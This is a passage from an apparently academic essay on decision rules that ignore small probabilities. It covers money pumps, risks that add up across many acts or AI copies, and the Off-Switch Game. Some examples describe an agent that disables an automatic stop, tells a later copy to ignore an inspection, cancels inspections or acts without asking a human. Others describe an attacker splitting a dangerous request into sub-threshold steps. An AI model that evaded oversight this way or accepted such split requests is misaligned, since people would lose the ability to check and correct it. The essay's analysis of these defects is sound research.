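Because of gambles like Pruss's game, an agent with a cutoff needs a procedure for deciding which unlikely outcomes to ignore. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any precise procedure leads to one of two bad results, so these troubles are not limited to particular formulas.

Suppose first that the agent applies the procedure to each option's own outcomes, as in tail discounting. The agent gives every option a single score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, though they violate independence. But an unlikely benefit then counts whenever the agent already thinks something equally good is likely enough, so the donor funds the hopeless research and Pascal pays the mugger.

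Suppose instead that the procedure looks at what changes between one option and another. The donor and Pascal now choose sensibly, but several changes that are each small enough to ignore can add up to one that is not. Barrett illustrates this with three options and a cutoff of 0.05:

| Option | 90% of cases | 5% of cases | 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
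| Medium | $1,000,050 | $1,000,050 | $50 |
| Hot | $1,000,100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that holds Cold and measures differences from what it has sees Medium as a gain of $50, because it trims the 5% chance of losing nearly a million. It pays $40 to switch. Medium is now the baseline, and Hot looks like another gain of $50, so the agent pays another $40. Switching from Hot back to Cold offers a 10% chance of gaining $999,900. Trimming removes only half of that chance, so the agent values the switch at about $55,000. A trader can therefore charge $50,000 for it, which leaves the agent holding Cold again and $50,080 poorer.

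The same three options produce cyclic preferences in an agent that uses quantile discounting and falls back on expected value when that rule does not settle a choice. The agent prefers Medium to Cold and Hot to Medium, because in each pair the preferred option is better over 95% of the ranking. But Hot is worse than Cold over 10% of the ranking, which is too much to ignore, so the agent falls back on expected value and prefers Cold to Hot.

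Tarsney points out that with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵, the circles would be around 10¹⁵ steps long, so a trader would have trouble leading anyone around one. This holds for quantile discounting alone, but once a designer adds expected value as the fallback, three options are again enough to form a circle if the stakes are large. Suppose the improvements are still $50 but the main prize is worth 10¹⁸ instead of a million. Each step down lowers the chance of the prize by 10⁻¹⁵, which the agent ignores, but the two steps together lower it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which the agent does not ignore.

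Cibinel concludes that we must either live with fanaticism or doubt that a general theory of rational choice is possible.

Barrett has written the fullest reply. On the first result, he answers that tail discounting is still an improvement on expected value, because it blocks the mugger whenever the agent gives only a negligible chance to anything comparably good. This is correct, and the estimate p × H shows how much protection is left. But the protection is weakest when an agent takes very large futures seriously, which is when an agent with unbounded utility needs it most. On the second, Barrett grants that an agent that measures from a baseline can be exploited, but replies that fanatical agents can be too, in ways he thinks are worse. Kosonen likewise notes that agents with unbounded utility are vulnerable to money pumps. This may be enough to show that a philosopher has no reason to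 prefer fanaticism. It is less useful to a designer, who can also choose a bounded utility function, because an agent that maximizes the expectation of one never trades in a circle.

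## Splitting a large risk into many small ones

An agent that applies its cutoff to one risk at a time can do a great deal of harm without ever counting any. If an act has a probability p of causing an accident, it has a probability 1 − p of passing safely. The chance that n independent acts all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and each act carries a risk of 0.9 in a million. The agent ignores the risk every time, but the total risk grows with each act.

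| Number of acts | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 in a million |
| 2 | 1.8 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 100,000 | 8.6% |
| 1 million | 59% |
| 5 million | 98.9% |

Two acts with risks just below the cutoff have a combined risk above it. Lowering the cutoff only delays the problem, because for any cutoff t, about 0.7/t such acts give an even chance of an accident.

Repetition has this effect only if the risks are at least partly independent. Kosonen imagines a googolplex of people who each meet Pascal's mugger. Either he has magic powers or he doesn't, so the chance that anybody gets the reward stays tiny even if they all pay him.

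### One act that affects many people

A single act can also spread a large risk across many people. In Kosonen's example, someone at a crowded celebration fires a gun into the air, which gives everybody a few seconds of excitement. The falling bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but very likely to hit somebody. If a million people each run a risk of 0.9 in a million, the chance of an injury is 90%. This is higher than the 59% in the table because one bullet hits at most one person, so the probabilities add up.

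If each person's tiny risk counts as zero, firing is better than not firing for everyone in the crowd. Under Ex Ante Pareto, a prospect that is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else is better overall. Combined with the cutoff, this principle implies that the shooter should fire. Kosonen concludes that anyone who ignores small probabilities must reject Ex Ante Pareto or else permit arbitrarily severe harms for little or no benefit. She accepts this consequence. She also thinks that people may sometimes consider only what is good for particular individuals, as parents do when they choose for their child.

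An agent that considers the crowd as a whole will not fire, because the probability of injuring somebody is far above the cutoff. The case is more troubling for software that decides for each user separately. Suppose a system controls the boilers in a million homes, and a new setting would save each household a few cents but carry a 0.9-in-a-million risk of fire. If the system assesses each home separately, it will ignore the risk and change the setting in all of them, with a 59% chance of at least one fire.

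### Many agents who each ignore their own part

In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are five million defense systems, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting the asteroid and a small cost to use. If all of them are fired, the chance of saving the Earth is 98.9%. But each operator counts the cost of firing and ignores the benefit because it is so improbable, so nobody fires.

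Derek Parfit called such situations Each-We Dilemmas, because each agent does better by the standards of its theory while the group does worse. They can arise even when the operators are all impartial altruists who share one moral theory, whereas the trouble in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from selfishness.

Voting has the same structure. One vote hardly ever decides an election, and a common argument for voting anyway is that the rare decisive vote affects millions of people. An agent that ignores small probabilities can't use that argument.

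How badly a group does depends partly on which version of the rule its members follow. Under state discounting, every operator does nothing, because the state in which its own shot makes the difference is below the cutoff. Tail discounting can give a better result because it still counts small changes in the middle of the range, as with Tarsney's voter. An operator that expects others to fire, and so gives the Earth a moderate chance of surviving, will fire too. An operator that expects nobody else to fire, and thinks the asteroid is almost certain to hit, ignores the possibility of survival because it falls in the upper tail. A group of tail discounters might therefore all fire or all do nothing, depending on what they expect of one another.

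### Many copies of one model

A company that runs many copies of one AI model faces both the problem of repeated acts and the asteroid problem, because each copy acts repeatedly and ignores its own small contribution to the total risk. If a million copies each perform one act a day with a 0.9 in a million risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 59% on the first day and 98.9% by the end of the fifth. A single copy would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing an accident in a year, so a developer who watched one copy for that long would probably see nothing wrong.

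People use different cutoffs, as Buffon and Daniel Bernoulli did, so some guard against risks that others ignore, but copies of an artificial agent with the same cutoff all ignore the same risks. Even Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion may not be low enough. If a million copies each made a thousand small control decisions a second, and every decision carried a risk just below that cutoff, the chance of an accident would reach 50% in about 16 days.

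Copies may also share a fault. Suppose there is a 0.9-in-a-million chance that the model is wrong about whether a certain command is safe, and a million copies use that command. Either all of them cause an accident or none do. The expected number of accidents is 0.9, the same as if the risks were independent, but the probability of any accident is still below the cutoff. Applying the cutoff to the combined risk from all copies would therefore catch the danger from independent accidents but still miss the shared fault, because the rule ignores an improbable outcome however many accidents it involves, just as it ignores the mugger's threat to a googolplex of victims.

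### Dividing a risk on purpose

Anyone who knows the cutoff can exploit it by splitting a large risk into parts that each fall below it. Suppose an attacker wants an agent that runs a chemical plant to do something with a 1 in 1,000 chance of rupturing a tank. The agent would refuse a direct request. But if the attacker can divide the job into 1,112 adjustments, each adding a risk of 0.9 in a million, the agent will treat every one as harmless. The attacker can also spread the requests over many copies of the agent, so that no copy receives more than a few.

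The agent can do the same thing without outside help or bad intent. Suppose a self-driving car travels at a speed that gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash per hour. If it makes ten decisions a second and checks the risk of each separately, each risk is about 3 in a billion, which is below the cutoff. The same speed would fail a check that covered the whole hour. An agent that searches for high-scoring plans would tend to find such divisions, because splitting a dangerous step into smaller ones improves the score without changing the actual danger.

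### Isaacs's objection

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs used the problem to argue against Nicholas Smith's claim that a rational agent may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), Isaacs argued that Smith's rule either violates dominance or permits taking arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

For example, a button might pay one cent per press, with each press carrying a 0.9-in-a-million risk of death. An agent that ignores this risk will judge that pressing is better than not pressing, because it gains a cent in every state it counts. The same is true of every later press. A million presses earn $10,000 and carry a 59% chance of death, and five million earn $50,000 and carry a 98.9% chance. The argument still holds if each press pays a hundredth of a cent or any smaller positive amount.

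Smith and Monton reply, according to Kosonen, that a person facing a series of relevantly similar choices must judge them together, and may ignore an outcome only if its total probability over the series is below the cutoff. Someone who expects to press the button a million times faces a 59% risk of death, which is too high to ignore, and $10,000 does not make up for it.

This reply is sensible, and it fits the account of seat belts in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which puts the lifetime odds of dying in a crash at about 1 in 100. But accepting it means giving up part of the original rule, because the agent now needs to know what else it is going to do, as well as the probability of an outcome, before it can decide whether to ignore that outcome.

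Evaluating decisions as a series also moves the agent closer to maximizing expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people consider each decision as part of a larger series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. A defender of the cutoff can accept this for risks that come up often and still apply the cutoff to gambles like the mugger's, which are unlikely to pay off even once in any realistic number of repetitions.

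### Which choices belong together

To program the reply, a designer has to define "relevantly similar" choices. One answer is that they involve the same kind of act, such as driving. But someone who drives on some days and cycles on others may not care which vehicle is involved in a fatal crash, and would then have reason to pool the risks of both. By the same reasoning, they should pool the risks of every choice that could be fatal. The total risk is then far above any plausible cutoff, so even the smallest risk of death counts.

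Narrow groups have the opposite fault. If the agent pools only drives on wet Tuesdays, the risk in each group may be small enough to ignore. This is the partition problem again, applied to acts instead of outcomes. Narrow groups also help the attacker at the chemical plant, who can disguise the 1,112 requests as different kinds of work, such as work on valves, temperatures or maintenance schedules. Grouping requests by the harm, here a ruptured tank, would defeat that disguise, as long as the agent can tell which requests contribute to the rupture.

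Pooling also leaves a sharp boundary. Kosonen points out that for some number k, the total risk of k choices is below the cutoff and the total risk of k + 1 is above it. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million and each act carries a risk of 0.09 in a million. The total is 0.99 in a million for 11 acts and 1.08 in a million for 12. An agent planning 11 acts ignores the danger and performs them all, but an agent planning 12 has to weigh the danger in every act and will perform none if it is serious enough.

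### Over what period

A designer might pool risks by the month. The agent could then perform 11 of these acts every month without ever counting the risk. After a century the total risk would be about 0.12%, more than a thousand times the cutoff.

Pooling over the agent's whole working life avoids this, but the agent must then predict how long it will run and what people will ask it to do. An agent that expects to be replaced tomorrow has few choices left to pool, so it may ignore a risk that a newly installed agent would take seriously. Its replacement also starts with an empty record, unless the designer transfers the old agent's record.

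The designer must also decide whether the pool includes acts the agent has already performed. Suppose the agent plans 12 acts and the pool includes only future ones. The agent takes the danger into account before the first act, but afterward only 11 remain, with a total risk of 0.99 in a million, so it ignores the danger for the rest of the series. If past acts also count, the agent stays careful to the end. But it then treats the twelfth act as dangerous because of 11 earlier acts that did no harm and no longer can, while an agent facing the same act for the first time would ignore the risk.

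Smith and Monton's approach avoids this awkward choice if the agent can adopt a policy for the whole series at the start and keep to it. Kosonen notes that their approach assumes rational agents can commit themselves to later choices.

### A sure death or an impossible calculation

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that the question of how widely to pool risks creates a dilemma for any rule that ignores small ones. They first argue that a larger population needs a lower cutoff, as Borel's scales already suggested. If each of 10²⁰ people faced a lifetime risk of death of 10⁻¹², an average of 100 million would die, yet the philosopher Martin Peterson thought nobody would doubt that a risk of that size is negligible.

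Suppose a country lets officials ignore an individual risk below one in a million if at most 1,000 people face it. A new chemical exposes 10 million people to a risk of death of 0.9 in a million each. If the country has 10,000 districts of 1,000 residents and each decides for itself, every district may ignore the risk. Nationally, the expected number of deaths is nine, and the chance of at least one is about 99.99%. The rule should not let anyone ignore a practically certain death. Letting officials choose whether to apply the rule by district or nationally would produce contradictory answers about the same chemical.

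The regulator could respond by judging the risk for the whole population. It would then also have to estimate the chemical's long-run effects, since a death ten years from now is as real as one today. Those effects depend on other decisions, including which further chemicals the country will approve. No regulator has that information, and Lundgren and Stefánsson suspect that even a perfect reasoner might lack it, since the future may not yet be settled. This undermines one of the more practical defenses of a cutoff, that it saves people with limited time and knowledge from analyzing every risk, because they would have to analyze all their risks together before they could apply the cutoff properly.

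A cutoff on expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) has the same problem, because small expected harms also add up.

Aven and Seif have defended the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* They restate the dilemma that the principle must be applied either locally or globally, and that both applications cause problems.

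The dilemma is a very strong objection to a rule that counts small risks as zero, but a weaker one to a rule that limits them. Regulators can set a total allowable risk for the whole system and then give each part a share, as they did for aircraft. They need a rough upper estimate of the number of risks, which is much easier to get than a forecast of every future decision. However, each small risk then uses up part of the total, so nobody is ignoring it.

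### Pooling across different agents

Judging one agent's choices together does not solve the asteroid case, because each operator may fire only once. Kosonen argues that agents who ignore small probabilities must also consider other agents' choices and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could lower their cutoffs until no such dilemma arises, or each could reason as if it faced everyone's choices one after another.

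An agent controls only its own act, so it is not obvious why it should care about the group's probability of success. A reader's comment on *Summary*, a forum digest of Kosonen's chapter, raises this objection for utilitarians, who rank their available options by the welfare each might produce. No option open to a single operator has the probability of success that five million operators have together. Kosonen offers several possible justifications for considering the group's probability. Groups may have reasons to act that give their members reasons to do their part, or perhaps people should follow whichever rules would have the best consequences if accepted.

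Another possible justification is evidential decision theory, according to which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. If other agents are similar enough to an operator, its decision to fire is good evidence that they will fire too, so it should reason as if it were choosing for all of them. This justification is strong for identical copies of one model that face the same problem, but weak for an agent that shares the danger with people or with models that other companies have trained differently.

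Pooling across agents also has the strange consequence that what an agent should do depends on choices that other agents face. The operator of a lone defense system should do nothing, but if there are five million systems, each operator should fire, even though the cost and success rate of each shot are the same. Kosonen extends this to a second asteroid case, in which every planet in a large group has its own incoming asteroid and a single, very unreliable defense system. If every planet tries, at least one will probably survive. If every operator ignores the other planets, none of them fires and no planet survives. An operator who takes the other planets into account fires only because those planets exist, even though it cannot affect them.

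This violates Separability, the principle that an agent's ranking of nearby options should not depend on what happens in distant places it can't affect. According to Kosonen, including fewer agents means that groups will fail together more often, but including more makes one's choices depend more on strangers. Including everyone might also mean that the cutoff almost never applies, since few independent risks are negligible in total across a large enough population.

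The agent would also have to know how many other agents there are. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, aliens and AI systems count. She also describes how the agent's reasoning could become circular. Suppose it thinks there is a tiny probability that countless other agents face choices like its own. Ignoring that possibility leaves few agents, so it seems right to ignore small probabilities. But if the agent takes the possibility into account, there are a great many agents, and it seems right not to ignore small probabilities.

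When anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can say how many copies of it are ignoring the same risk. A company can count only the copies it runs on its own servers.

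## Sequences of choices and agents that can bind themselves

Judging similar risks together keeps an agent from ignoring a danger that it has split into many parts. A single gamble can cause a different problem, because the probability of an outcome changes as the agent learns more. A loss with a 1% chance in the morning may have a 50% chance by noon. An agent whose cutoff lies between those figures ignores the loss when it plans in the morning, then wants to abandon its plans at noon. Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton's proposal to group similar choices does not prevent this.

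### How mixing breaks Independence

Kosonen's example has three prospects:

- A gives nothing for certain.
- B gives an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for certain.

Any sensible agent prefers A to B. Suppose one mixture gives a 2% chance of A and a 98% chance of C, and a second gives B in place of A. Independence requires the agent to prefer the mixture containing A. Both mixtures give the same dollar 98% of the time, and in the remaining 2% the agent would rather have A than B.

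Tail discounting with a cutoff of 1% reverses this preference.

| Mixture | Win $1 | Get nothing | Lose $1,000,000 | Ordinary expected value | Score after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2%, C at 98% | 98% | 2% | 0% | $0.98 | $0.99 |
| B at 2%, C at 98% | 99% | 0% | 1% | −$9,999.01 | $1.00 |

The loss has a 50% chance in B alone but only a 1% chance in the mixture, so the agent trims it entirely. In the other mixture, trimming removes only half of the 2% chance of getting nothing. The agent therefore prefers the B mixture by about a cent, and would do so even if the loss were a trillion dollars. Even if B had a 99% chance of the loss, mixing it with C at 1.01% to 98.99% would still bring the overall chance of the loss just below 1%.

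Lowering the cutoff does not help, because giving B a small enough share of the mixture pushes the probability of its loss below any cutoff. The same problem arises with gains. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the agent prefers a 50% chance of $10 million to a sure $1,000. If it has a 1.5-in-a-million chance of receiving whichever it picks, its chance of the $10 million falls to 0.75 in a million, which it ignores. Its chance of the $1,000 is still above the cutoff, so it now prefers the $1,000. Kosonen shows that naive, lexical, state, stochastic and tail discounting all violate Independence in this way.

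### The Independence Money Pump

Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that violating Independence also leaves these agents open to exploitation. Gustafsson (2022) defends that axiom in *Money-Pump Arguments* using the Independence Money Pump, which, unlike the Continuity scheme, does not involve selling the agent anything.

With the numbers above, the agent starts out holding the B mixture and knows the whole sequence in advance:

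1. A trader offers to swap the B mixture for an identical one that pays half a cent less in every case. If the agent accepts, there are no more choices.
2. If it declines, chance decides between B and C. The agent has a 98% chance of getting C, and then it keeps its dollar.
3. If chance selects B instead, the trader offers to swap B for A, free of charge.

The agent works backward from the last choice. At step 3, B has a 50% chance of losing a million dollars, which is far too likely to ignore, so the agent would take A. Declining at step 1 therefore gives it the A mixture, which scores about 99 cents. Accepting gives it the B mixture minus the fee, which scores 99.5 cents, so it accepts.

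If the agent had declined both offers, it would have kept the B mixture and been half a cent better off whatever happened. Instead, it paid to avoid a free exchange that any sensible agent would welcome. Worse, it now has a 1% chance of losing a million dollars, which it could have avoided by declining the first offer and accepting the second.

Baseline tail discounting avoids this sequence. Relative to the B mixture, the A mixture offers a 1% chance of gaining a million dollars and a 1% chance of losing one dollar. The agent ignores both possibilities, and the tie-breaker then favors A. But Kosonen says the problem returns if the agent starts with something else and the trader offers it the B mixture.

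The pump also assumes that the agent uses backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and planning around them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that some theorists reject backward induction, just as others reject Independence. An agent that chooses in some other way might therefore avoid the pump.

### Choosing one step at a time

A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the last. At step 1, it compares the B mixture with the same mixture minus half a cent and declines. At step 3, it prefers A to B and swaps. This is the right behavior, although the agent gets there by ignoring its own future choices.

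Kosonen defeats this policy by reversing the pump. The agent starts with the A mixture, and the trader offers the B mixture for half a cent. A myopic agent accepts, because 99.5 cents is more than 99. If chance then selects B, the trader offers to swap it for A, and the agent accepts again, which leaves it where it started but half a cent poorer. The trader can charge far more for the second swap, because the agent then values B at about −$500,000 and would pay $400,000 to be rid of it. An agent that looked ahead would foresee this and decline the first offer.

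Myopic agents can also pursue the long shots that a cutoff was supposed to exclude. In another of Kosonen's cases, the cutoff is just below 1%. The agent is first offered a 1% chance of winning $10 and a 99% chance of losing one cent. If it wins, it can exchange the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it can exchange the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million. Each 1% chance is above the cutoff, so the agent counts the prize and accepts every offer. At the start, its chance of getting the $10 million is one in a million, and further rounds would make the final prize even less likely.

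### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it unless something unexpected happens. In the original pump, it plans to decline both offers, so it pays nothing and keeps the B mixture, as it wanted.

However, if chance selects B, the agent must turn down the free swap and accept a 50% chance of losing a million dollars when it could have been certain of losing nothing. A defender can reply that sticking to a plan always involves some choices that would look bad on their own. Kosonen is willing to accept such choices for gains, where the agent might have to keep a sure $1,000 instead of taking a 50% chance of $10 million. She thinks even a resolute agent can't reasonably stick to the plan for losses, since the loss can be of any size and almost certain to happen.

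This makes a cutoff harder to defend than some other departures from Independence. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These preferences also conflict with Independence, but someone who holds them could avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan, without doing anything outrageous.

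Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in general, and three of his objections matter for a machine. An agent that follows its plan while preferring to abandon it acts against everything it cares about at that moment. An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan concedes that its old ones were defective. An agent that makes it impossible to abandon the plan uses an option that was not part of the original problem, and the trader can pick a case where that option costs too much.

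### Screening out bad plans

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation for agents with cyclic preferences. Under this policy, an agent avoids any step that could lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list. Kosonen adapts the policy to gambles by applying it to plans. The agent in the pump has three plans: the B mixture for free, the B mixture minus the fee, and the A mixture. It would choose the first, but accepting leads to the second and declining leads to the third. Since both steps lead to a plan it would not have chosen, the agent cannot use self-regulation to decide between them.

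A narrower rule forbids paying for a plan that the agent could keep for free. Under this rule, the agent declines the first offer and takes A at the second, which is sensible. Kosonen responds with a case in which the agent starts with the A mixture and can buy the B mixture either for 0.4 cents, with a later offer to swap B for A, or for 0.8 cents, with no later offer. The agent pays 0.8 cents because it knows it would accept the later offer and end up with the A mixture again. The narrower rule allows this because the agent did not already own the B mixture, even though the agent pays twice as much as necessary.

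The designer could also forbid plans that give the agent something it could get for less. The agent then buys nothing and keeps the A mixture. Kosonen considers this arbitrary, because the agent rejects an overpriced plan in favor of one that it likes even less. An engineer might not mind, because the A mixture is by far the safer of the two. Her other objection is harder to dismiss. In the original pump, the trader can offer a mixture in which the chance of B is 1.9999% instead of 2%. Neither rule forbids this trade, because the new mixture is slightly different from the one the agent has, so the agent pays half a cent for a tiny change in the chance of B.

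### Whether exploitability shows irrationality

A defender of the cutoff can say that the agent did not pay for something it could have kept, because it was going to swap B for A and so never had the option of keeping the B mixture for free. Kosonen replies that the agent's own preferences removed that option, and the argument is about those preferences. Gustafsson allows that an agent can be perfectly rational and still lose money to someone with better information, but here the agent knows every step in advance.

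Kosonen's other argument does not need a trader, so pointing out that unbounded expected utility maximizers are exploitable too does not answer it. Suppose the agent can lock in its choice between A and B before chance decides whether it will face that choice. It locks in B. Kosonen acknowledges the possible objection that calling this irrational just restates the complaint that the agent prefers the B mixture. That may be a fair point in a philosophical debate, but it will not reassure the machine's owner, who now faces a 1% chance of losing a million dollars for an advantage that the machine values at one cent.

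### Locking in choices before learning more

The problem remains even with a realistic cutoff. Suppose an agent with a cutoff of one in a million runs a chemical plant. Today's inspection has a 50% chance of finding a worn valve. Running the plant with a worn valve carries a 1.9-in-a-million chance of an explosion, which would be as bad as losing ten million days of output. A sound valve carries no risk, and stopping to replace a worn one loses a day's output.

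If the inspection finds wear, the danger is above the cutoff and the agent stops the plant. Before the inspection, the overall chance of an explosion is only 0.95 in a million, so the agent ignores it. Here is how two policies compare at that point, in days of output:

| Policy | Expected value | Score after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, and stop if the valve is worn | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Run whatever the inspection finds | −8.5 | 1 |

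The agent would like to commit to the second policy. It might disable the automatic stop, or instruct the copy that takes over at noon to ignore the result. If it cannot bind itself, it can cancel the inspection, and it would give up almost half a day's output to do so.

An ordinary expected utility maximizer would never cancel a free inspection. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the theorem behind this, which the mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent will learn one of several findings E before choosing an act f. Then

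Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) ≥ max EU(f)

The left side is the value of choosing after learning the finding, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Every act available now will still be available later, so the information cannot make the agent worse off in expectation. In the plant, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0, the value of stopping without an inspection. For the agent with a cutoff, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1, which reverses the inequality.

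Neth applies the point to human oversight using the Off-Switch Game, in which a robot is unsure whether people will like an action. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let a human veto it. In one example, an assistant thinks booking an expensive hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the user approves 60% of the time and gains 30 on average when she does. The robot defers because the human's answer is useful information. Neth points out that an agent whose decision theory relaxes Independence may not value that information, and so may not defer.

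A cutoff can remove almost all of an agent's reason to defer to a human. Suppose an action has a 0.95-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the human would veto it only in that case. With a cutoff of one in a million, the agent ignores this risk and gives acting and asking the same score. A tie-breaker will make it ask if asking has no drawback, but even the slightest delay will make it act without asking.

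An assistant that keeps to expected utility may not defer to the user either. Neth calculates that if the assistant is 90% sure the user will like the hotel, even a chance of about 1.2% that her answer is misleading makes it better to book without asking. Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to update its probabilities correctly, and exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic problems.

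### Replacing the rule

An agent that can edit itself might remove a defect like this, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) takes it as a fact that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives as freely as people change their desires. Disabling a stop or leaving instructions for a later copy is much easier, so agents may be able to make commitments well before they can rewrite their decision rules.

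If an agent could rewrite its rule, it would have to judge the new rule by the old one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use this principle to argue that an advanced AI might make itself immune to Pascal's mugging. They imagine a machine that values only paperclips. Someone threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless the machine hands over some resources, and a 10⁻¹² probability that the threat is real is enough to make it comply. It might therefore change its utility function so that it no longer gains by giving in. This usually requires that the change leaves the machine better off by its current values, that it cares how others treat it, and that others can at least partly see what it values, because a secret change would not deter them.

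Even a visible change might not be worth making. By the machine's original values, giving in to a threat is a good bet, so the change helps only by discouraging threats. That benefit has to outweigh the risk that someone makes a genuine threat anyway, the machine refuses, and a catastrophe follows. With unbounded utility, even a minute chance of this could make the change a bad choice.

*Closest stable alternative preferences* argues that an agent that does not maximize expected utility is under pressure to turn itself into one that does, and that the pressure grows with its chance of meeting money pumps. In Kosonen's example, an agent that already has a cutoff is under pressure to change, but into a resolute agent rather than an expected utility maximizer. At the first step, the agent can use its current rule to compare possible successors. A successor that maximized expected utility would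 decline the trader's first offer and end up with the A mixture, which scores 99 cents. A resolute successor would keep the B mixture, which scores a dollar, so the agent would build the resolute one.

That is closer to the view in *On The Independence Axiom*, which argues that agents can drop Independence without becoming exploitable, and that the most stable agents under reflection may be ones that violate it. The essay appeals to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for every situation in advance and does not revise it after making observations. Such an agent would not pay the trader. But if it chose its policy using a cutoff, it would also run the plant with a worn valve. The policy would be stable in the sense that the agent would see no reason to change it, but it would still endanger the people working near the valve.

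Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggests that even a highly capable system could permanently retain weaknesses that designers can introduce and that cause obvious mistakes in unusual situations but seldom affect ordinary performance. A probability cutoff could be such a weakness, because the agent would use the cutoff itself to decide whether the cutoff needed repair.

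The behavior of an agent that binds itself also depends on when it does so. If it fixes its policy before the inspection, it runs the plant with the worn valve, but an identical agent switched on after the inspection stops the plant. A designer could prevent such commitments. Both agents would then stop the plant once they knew about the wear, but the first would still have tried to cancel the inspection.

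## Ignoring possibilities because the evidence for them is weak

Every rule so far treats Pascal's guess about the mugger the same as an equally small probability that rests on good evidence, such as the chance of a long run of tails with a fair coin. Several philosophers would let an agent ignore a possibility because the evidence for it is poor, not just because its probability is small. They disagree about what makes evidence poor, and each answer requires the agent to make a judgement that comparing a probability with t does not.

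### Evidence too coarse to separate a tiny probability from zero

*An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay by Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities, distinguishes known chances from probabilities that mostly reflect ignorance. A regulated roulette wheel has 18 red pockets out of 38, so red has a 47.4% chance. In an unfamiliar casino, a player might think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to land on black every time, and should then give red a probability of 23.7%. Neither kind of wheel lands on red 23.7% of the time, because the figure is an average across the player's two theories. Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ is also an average across theories, but much vaguer ones.

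Clatterbuck lists four objections to a cutoff on known chances:

- It ignores outcomes that matter, as when none of the asteroid operators fires.
- It gives no guidance below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 in 100 million, an agent offered one of two free missile launchers sees no difference between a 1 in 1 billion chance of success and a 1 in 2 billion chance. If it consults the real probabilities to choose a launcher, it has no good reason to disregard them when deciding whether to launch at all.
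- It makes the principles of choice change abruptly. The agent prefers a 50% chance to a 49% chance, and 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, and then at some point stops caring.
- Nobody can say why the cutoff should be in one place and not another.

Her alternative bases the cutoff on how precise the agent's evidence is. With a ruler marked only in centimeters, you can't tell a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide. Similarly, if an agent can't tell from its evidence whether a probability is one in a billion or zero, it may treat the two as the same. This gives a reason for the cutoff's position, though someone still has to decide how imprecise the evidence must be. The principles of choice stay the same, and the agent only loses the ability to apply them. Zero is a working assumption, so if the evidence does show which of the two launchers is better, the agent can drop the assumption and choose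 that one.

Clatterbuck borrows an example from Monton to explain why an agent may ignore outcomes that matter. A mugger promises a billion dollars in exchange for the agent's wallet, but a second mugger may offer two billion to anyone who still has a wallet. Whether to hand over the wallet to the first mugger then depends on whether the second is more than half as likely to deliver as the first, and nobody has any evidence about that.

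The asteroid case is harder. Suppose an operator knows only that a missile's chance of success lies between zero and 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck admits that rounding this chance down to zero seems reckless. Her best answer relies on the philosopher Sarah Moss's view that an agent may act on any probability in such a range and may choose one for practical reasons. On this view, the operator should act on a probability near the top of the range, because losing the Earth is worse than wasting a missile.

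The mugger can use the same argument, since losing a wallet is much less bad than missing 10¹⁸ happy days. Clatterbuck can reply that the mugger's offer has far-fetched possibilities on both sides, including the rival mugger, and that rounding down is most acceptable when errors in either direction could be serious. But the verdict then depends on whether the agent thinks of the rival, and an agent that considers only the mugger's promise will still pay.

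The rule may also permit too much. Clatterbuck notes that if an agent always gives some weight to a theory on which an event is impossible, its range of probabilities for that event always includes zero, so it may ignore any event it likes. And because she would round off all probabilities, not only tiny ones, an agent could treat 50.001% as 50%. Ten thousand successive increases of that size would raise 50% to 60%, so the problem of small risks adding up also arises for probabilities near 50%.

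### Acting on what one knows

In a related proposal, the agent ignores every possibility it knows to be false and maximizes expected utility over the rest. Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) develops this proposal from two ideas, that knowledge should guide action and that people know many non-trivial things. Pascal presumably knows that the mugger has no magic powers, so he keeps his wallet no matter what the mugger promises.

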